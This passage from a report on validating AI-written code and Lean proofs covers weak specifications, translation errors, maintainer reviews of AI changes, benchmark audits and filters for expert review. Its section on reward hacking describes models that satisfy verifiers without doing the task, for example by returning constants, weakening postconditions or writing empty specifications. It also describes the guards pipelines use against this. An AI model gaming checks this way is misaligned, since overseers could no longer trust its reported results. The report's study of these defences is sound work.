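Experts also leave gaps in their specifications. Silva and colleagues describe a 2017 study of IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating several computers. IronFleet's code ensured that each request ran exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When the 2017 researchers disabled that protection with a small patch, the system still passed verification.

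### Running the postcondition and the translation

Another test is to run the postcondition as a program on outputs known to be right or wrong. It should accept every right output and reject every wrong one. The weak postcondition for `Max` fails this test because it accepts 0 as the answer for [5, 3, 7].

Xie and colleagues checked VeriContest with Post2Exe, a tool they built to turn postconditions into code that can be run on right and wrong outputs. They got the right outputs from their verified programs, and the wrong ones by running deliberately flawed versions of those programs and by altering some right outputs directly. The median problem had about 270 right outputs and 2,610 wrong ones. Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the others, such as those that refer to an unlimited range of numbers.

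The tool found 60 incomplete postconditions, although experts had reviewed the specifications for completeness. One problem is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted [−9, −8] because it did not require each position to be −1 or non-negative. A reviewer could easily overlook this gap, since no reasonable implementation would return −9.

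Post2Exe requires known correct answers. Benchmarks include them, but a developer with a new request usually has none and would have to work out some examples by hand. Even a few examples should catch the crudest gaps, though they would miss many subtle ones.

Verification can also fail when a pipeline translates a program into another language and verifies the translation, because the proof applies to the original program only if the translation is accurate. *A Trust Ledger and an Execution Check* (Singavarapu and Bhatt, 2026) describes a translator from C to Lean that uses fixed rules and no language model. It leaves a labelled gap wherever it cannot handle a piece of code, and the usual measure of progress is how much code has no gaps.

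The number of gaps did not reveal several serious mistakes. In C, a single character such as 'x' is a number, but the translator treated it as text. A loop that should have counted the letter x therefore returned 0 for every input. The researchers found the fault by running the translation and comparing its results with those of the compiled C program, which counted 3, 2 and 0 on three test inputs. Repairing the fault left the number of gaps in a large sample of SQLite code unchanged at 5,033. In another case, the translator turned a loop that should always run at least once into one that might not run at all.

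Each permanent test for these faults is about 40 lines long and takes a few seconds to build. Singavarapu and Bhatt ran such comparisons only on small hand-written examples, so their results show that silent errors occur but not how often. A model that translates code could make the same kind of error.

Serbanuta and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale. They ran 105 of their translated programs, about a tenth of the benchmark, on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched the original Rust program's. They also ran the 1,007 restated specifications on the benchmark's right and wrong outputs, which validated 658 of them. For most of the others they relied on review by an agent, but in two groups the review covered only a sample of 40 out of 178 specifications. The review found no weakened specification.

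### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

Weak specifications matter more when a model is rewarded for passing. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) defines "reward hacking" as an agent obtaining a reward without accomplishing the intended task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports an example in which a model trained on a verifier's verdicts quickly began to produce short, repetitive outputs. In one task, the postcondition required only a non-negative number, so a constant answer earned the full reward. In others, the specification contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model could call it.

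The verifier was right each time, because those programs did meet their specifications. Bursuc and colleagues likewise do not count a trivial answer to a weak specification as cheating. They use that term only for bypassing the proof checker, for instance by changing the specification or telling the verifier to assume what it should prove.

The incentive to game the verifier is stronger when a model also writes the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) points out that an empty specification that verifies can earn more reward than a meaningful one whose proof fails. Its training method therefore gives no reward for conditions that are always true, for impossible preconditions or for changes to the program. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses a reward that checks whether the model has proved each condition or only made it easy to satisfy. *ExVerus* (2026) found easily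 satisfied conditions in many tasks from a machine-generated dataset and kept only 67 tasks after filtering.

A repair loop creates similar pressure without any training. If the verifier reports that it cannot prove a postcondition, the model can clear the error either by fixing the program or by weakening the postcondition. Pipelines use several kinds of guard against this:

- Bursuc and colleagues let the model fill in only marked sections of a file. Their software inserts these into the original, so the model has no direct way to edit the specification, and it also scans for known shortcuts.
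- Breen and colleagues let the model return the whole file, then check that every original precondition and postcondition is still there. They ban commands that skip proofs, and a second model looks for subtler changes, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.
- Serbanuta and colleagues require everything except the proof to be identical to the original, byte for byte. They also forbid extra axioms, and in the main run they rechecked every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

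The rule about preserving clauses looks weaker than the other two. As Breen and colleagues describe it, the rule would let a model keep every original clause but add a precondition, so the guarantee would cover fewer inputs. The second model would have to catch this.

The program that runs the checks needs protection too. *Multi-step SWE* treats an agent's code as potentially hostile. It runs the code under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the file that records the reward, and it stops the agent's processes before computing the score.

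All of these guards assume that the original specification is worth protecting. If a model writes both the specification and the program, locking the specification file would also preserve any weak postcondition in it. Before locking the file, a developer would need to test whether the specification accepts a trivial program or a few wrong answers, and then have someone who knows the request read it.

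## Studies of expert review

Experts can catch errors that a validator's rules don't cover, but they also miss errors, reject good work and disagree with one another. Some of the best measurements come from software projects, where maintainers already decide which changes to accept and can judge model-written ones the same way.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written them for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged into their main code. Nobody told them who or what had written each change.

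The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes and, by calculation from METR's figures, about 38% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. METR divides the models' merge rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness. After this adjustment, the maintainers still rejected roughly half of the test-passing AI changes, and merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

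The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found basic functional faults in more of its passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, the changes for many issues went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so the merge rate hardly rose.

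METR stresses that each agent had one attempt and never received the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. Style comments are often specific enough for a model to act on, so even one round of revision might have made many of the rejected changes acceptable.

The adjustment for strictness also assumes, in effect, that reviewers never accept a bad change and that they reject good human and AI changes at the same rate. If a share *e* of the changes is unfit to merge, and reviewers reject a share *f* of the good ones and accept a share *m* of the bad ones, they merge (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *em* of the total. With *m* at zero, *f* at 32% and a merge rate of 38%, *e* is 44%. If the maintainers wrongly accepted one bad change in ten, *e* would be 52%. The baseline is also uncertain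 because it comes from only 47 human changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

### Newer models and stricter criteria

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tested newer models on FrontierCode, a benchmark that turns maintainers' judgement into fixed criteria. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blocking, which means that a maintainer would refuse a change for failing any one of them. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score.

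One task is to write a helper function that prints every warning to the standard error stream. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly to the stream. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the helper, so a test of the output wouldn't detect the difference. But if someone later changed where the helper sends warnings, only the first line of each long warning would go to the new destination. The maintainer made sending every line through the helper a blocking criterion.

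The benchmark still uses programs for most of the checking. For example, it runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They must fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code can't detect the problem. The benchmark also limits the size of a change and which files it may touch. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

Each task author also tests the criteria for false acceptances by writing a deliberately wrong or lazy solution and checking whether it passes. The author then tests for false rejections by writing a correct but unusual solution and checking whether it fails. Any developer could test a validator this way before building a repair loop around it.

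Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. The table shows average scores for four of the eight models in the October results.

| Version | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 42.8% | 26.3% | 17.7% |

These scores are not merge rates. Opus 5.5 cleared every blocking criterion in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably more, because blocked solutions score zero and no solution scores above 100%. The results also can't be compared directly with METR's, because these tasks are much larger and the prompts leave more for the model to work out.

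The second version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. A prompt might describe a bug in one part of the program when the same bug also exists in a similar part nearby. A model that fixes only the first has done what the prompt asked, and its solution would pass a test written for that one bug. Someone has to know to look for the missing second fix, as with the snapshot missing from the incident checklist. Once a maintainer has written a criterion for it, a program can check for it in every later solution.

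### Tests that reject correct code

An expert can also overrule a validator that is too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public coding tasks. The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding design and contamination problems in SWE-bench Verified.

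An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers also reviewed each task separately. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

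Some tests required implementation details that the prompt never mentioned, so they rejected working programs. Some prompts left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, and others pointed the model toward the wrong behaviour. In a fourth group, the tests checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix.

The high pass rate did not mean that the tests were sound. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. It may have passed some because their tests were weak, and others because it guessed an unstated detail from the surrounding code or had seen the solution in training.

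Resampling until such a test passes can give worse results than using no validator. Suppose a model's first draft is right 80% of the time, and a test rejects 95% of correct programs because they don't use a function name that the task never stated. The test checks little else, so it accepts 10% of wrong programs. By the formula for accepted outputs, a program that passes is then right only 67% of the time.

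The effect of error feedback depends on the fault. A model can harmlessly rename its function when the error message reveals the expected name, but if the test expects the wrong behaviour, following the feedback turns a correct program into a wrong one. A person who reads the request alongside the failing test can usually tell these cases apart, so a developer should have someone check the test itself when several different solutions fail it in the same way.

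METR found little sign of overly strict tests in the part of SWE-bench Verified it studied. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. The sample is small, so the result is consistent with a true rate of such issues of nearly 20%. People had also already screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid fixes.

### The review of the Yang–Mills proof

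In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, checked in Lean, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the result settles part of a Millennium Prize problem. The material ran to 1,147 pages, according to *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (Lausson, 2026). OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who decided to check it before publishing it.

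*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports on a committee's review of the proof in a series of statements. Lean had already checked the steps of the proof, so the committee could concentrate on what it established. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the Lean version with the informal treatment.

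The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. It wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

A simpler theory illustrates how a valid theorem can be too weak. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to prove that a theory of non-interacting particles satisfies a standard set of axioms for quantum field theory. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies those axioms would therefore be true even if no Yang–Mills theory did. The committee reported a different weakness. The fault in this example resembles that of the postcondition that let a Dafny method return 0 for every list, but recognising it takes far more knowledge. The committee included Michael Douglas, who had worked on the formalisation, and Arthur Jaffe, whose name the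 axioms carry.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. Lean checks whether each step follows but does not check attribution, so it could not have caught this.

The closed review drew criticism. In *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve*, Lausson (2026) reports that nine mathematicians asked OpenAI to publish without delay. Publication would have let many more experts look for errors at once. Douglas and colleagues reply that a short, fixed delay lets readers receive a result with an account of what it establishes, and their discovery of the weak theorem supports this. But they accept that a group applying such a policy should not also set it. On 25 November they released OpenAI's remaining material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they knew about.

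This division of labour worked well, but it would be difficult to repeat for every machine-written proof. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error. The post argues that readers need to run certain tests before trusting AI-generated Lean code, and that nobody has yet done this systematically for the OpenAI papers.

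### How reliable the reviewers are

In METR's study, maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had already accepted. They mostly disagreed with the earlier decisions over finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. Standards may also have shifted since the projects merged these changes, and the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks. METR gave each change to only one maintainer, so the study did not measure how often two maintainers would disagree about the same change.

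Maintainers also accept changes with mistakes in them. When Cognition built FrontierCode 2.0, its audits often found subtle faults in reference solutions taken from the projects. The final reference differs from the change the maintainers originally merged in 80% of tasks, compared with 60% in the first version. Some of these differences may only reflect how Cognition framed the task. But in one case, an auditing agent found a security flaw in the project's own code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

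Formal statements are also hard to get right, even when they are short and many people care about them. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal versions of the prize problems, includes a log of corrections. Contributors closed a loophole in the Navier–Stokes statement in April 2026. They removed another fault in June, but it came back in July and they removed it again in September. An independent review that month corrected more errors, including one in the Yang–Mills statement. Experts had similar difficulty in other studies. They passed 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest and disagreed on up to a quarter of the Lean statements in the textbook audit.

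People and models can also notice different faults. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent route did so for 4.1%. When the agents named a type of fault, the engineers' labels overlapped with theirs 74% of the time. The engineers tended to give a task several labels. Using both routes would catch more faults than using either alone, but either could be wrong when they disagree.

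A reviewer may trust an output too much because a validator has already accepted it. METR told its maintainers that the changes had passed an automatic grader, and they still rejected most of the AI-written ones, so experienced reviewers do not simply defer to a passing test. But METR told every maintainer this, so the study cannot show whether they would have been stricter without the information. To guard against the same problem, OpenAI had its engineers form their own judgement from the task, its tests and the reference solution before they read the automated analysis. A developer could do this with little effort by hiding the validator's verdict until the reviewer has made a first decision.

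None of these reviewers worked under much time pressure. METR paid by the hour and gave a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly, OpenAI assigned five engineers to each task, and a FrontierCode task took at least a working week. A reviewer who has to approve a hundred generated files in a morning will probably miss more, but these studies did not vary the time available, so they did not measure the difference.

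They also do not give a rate of missed errors, because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. A developer can measure that rate by planting known errors in a batch of outputs, as Nusrat did when testing models on medical physics calculations. The batch has to be fairly large, because if a reviewer catches seven of ten planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, a difference between two reviewers' catch rates that was smaller than this range nearly doubled the share of approved outputs that were wrong.

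### Filtering candidates before an expert sees them

When a model can produce candidate solutions faster than experts can read them, a filter can remove some of the wrong ones before expert review, but it may also discard the rare correct one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, limit the share of correct solutions that the filter may reject, then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible within that limit.

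With *p* as the share of candidates that are right, *a* as the false-acceptance rate and *r* as the false-rejection rate, an expert has to read on average

1 + (1 − *p*)*a* / (*p*(1 − *r*))

candidates for each right one that gets through. This is the inverse of the formula for the chance that an accepted output is right. If 5% of candidates are right and there is no filter, the expert reads 20 for each right one. A filter that rejects 60% of wrong candidates and 5% of right ones reduces this to 9.

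Their system, OSVerify, rests on the idea that it is easier to check a specific accusation than to search a whole solution for something wrong. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts, then splits those parts again, until the pieces are small or it reaches a set depth.
2. For the whole solution and every piece, the model lists possible errors and explains why each might matter.
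3. The model then considers each proposed error separately and judges whether it is unreal, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this several times for each one.
4. If the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a threshold, the system rejects the solution.

On FirstProof-Eval, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the same model was much better at judging proposed errors than whole solutions. It scored 0.90 on the errors and 0.68 on the solutions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

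The next table compares OSVerify with a vote among repeated verdicts on the whole solution. All three methods use the open model gpt-oss-120b. The figures are the share of incorrect solutions rejected when the filter may reject at most 5% of correct ones.

| Method | Putnam100 | H2V | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdicts with a vote | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
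| OSVerify, with training for step 3 | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer wrong solutions on average than voting did, and that the trained version sent 57% fewer. Those averages match the results for gpt-oss-120b. For their other model, gpt-5-mini, the same calculation gives about 35% fewer wrong solutions without training. If 5% of candidates on FirstProof-Eval were correct, an expert would read about 14 candidates for each correct one after voting, 9 after OSVerify and between 8 and 9 after the trained version.

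The limit on false rejections is harder to guarantee in practice. Nie and colleagues set their thresholds using solutions whose correctness they already knew. They largely leave aside how to choose a threshold for new material, though they suggest estimating it from a small labelled sample. Allowing no false rejections can also make the filter useless. Under that limit, the untrained gpt-oss-120b version rejected none of the wrong solutions on Putnam100, though the trained version rejected 85.8%.

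Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the model doing the checking. They also tried the system on current research, where it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they gave it. As part of a larger problem-solving system, it helped to prove three open conjectures, and experts then confirmed the proofs. The filter gave those experts better material to check but did not replace their judgement.

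### Links from values to their sources

Reviewers also spend a lot of time finding where a value came from. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* describes SymGen, a system that links values in a model's answer to the cells of a source table. To give a basketball team's name, for example, the model writes a reference to the cell that contains it, and a program then copies the cell's text into the answer. The reviewer can hover over a highlighted value to see its source, and needs to look more closely at text that isn't highlighted.

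In a user study, people checked answers about 20% faster with SymGen than with standard methods, and most found the job easier. The saving is useful but modest. If each answer takes 20% less time, an expert who could check 100 a day could now check 125.

The text SymGen copies always matches the cell it was copied from, but that may be the wrong cell, and MIT EECS warns that a reviewer might not notice. If a report gives the home team's score instead of the visitors', the highlighting will look the same as it does for a correct value. SymGen also works only with structured data such as tables, so it can't yet help with a checklist in running prose.

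These links can expose invented content but not omissions, as is also true of requiring a model to quote its source for each claim. To help with omissions, a developer could also highlight the cells or steps in the source that nothing in the output refers to. The reviewer would then have to decide whether each one was left out by mistake, which is much easier than noticing its absence unaided.

### Reviewing by risk or by sample

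If experts cannot read every accepted output, they can start with those most likely to be wrong, such as outputs that needed many attempts or that two checkers disagree on. OpenAI took this approach in its SWE-Bench Pro audit, where a filter selected 286 of the 731 tasks for engineers to review. The engineers judged 87% of those to be broken. They did not review the other 445, which may include broken tasks that the filter missed.

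A random sample, by contrast, is used to estimate how many errors remain. In the textbook audit, for example, an expert read 70 statements and found 3 unfaithful, which gives an estimated error rate of 4% (95% confidence interval about 1–12%). If a sample of *n* outputs contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, so an expert would have to read roughly 300 outputs without finding an error to be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. These estimates assume that the expert catches every error in the sample, so real error rates may be higher.

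An expert can divide their time between the two methods. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accepted outputs are wrong, and that an expert has time to read 200 and catches 70% of the wrong ones they read. A random 200 would contain about 20 wrong outputs, and the expert would catch about 14. If a risk signal selected 200 outputs that included 60 of the wrong ones, the expert would catch about 42.

An expert who read 150 of the flagged outputs and a random 50 of the others would catch about 33 errors. The developer would get nine fewer corrections but would gain a rough measure of what the risk signal misses. If the expert found ten errors in those 50 unflagged outputs instead of the expected one or two, the developer would know not to rely on the signal.
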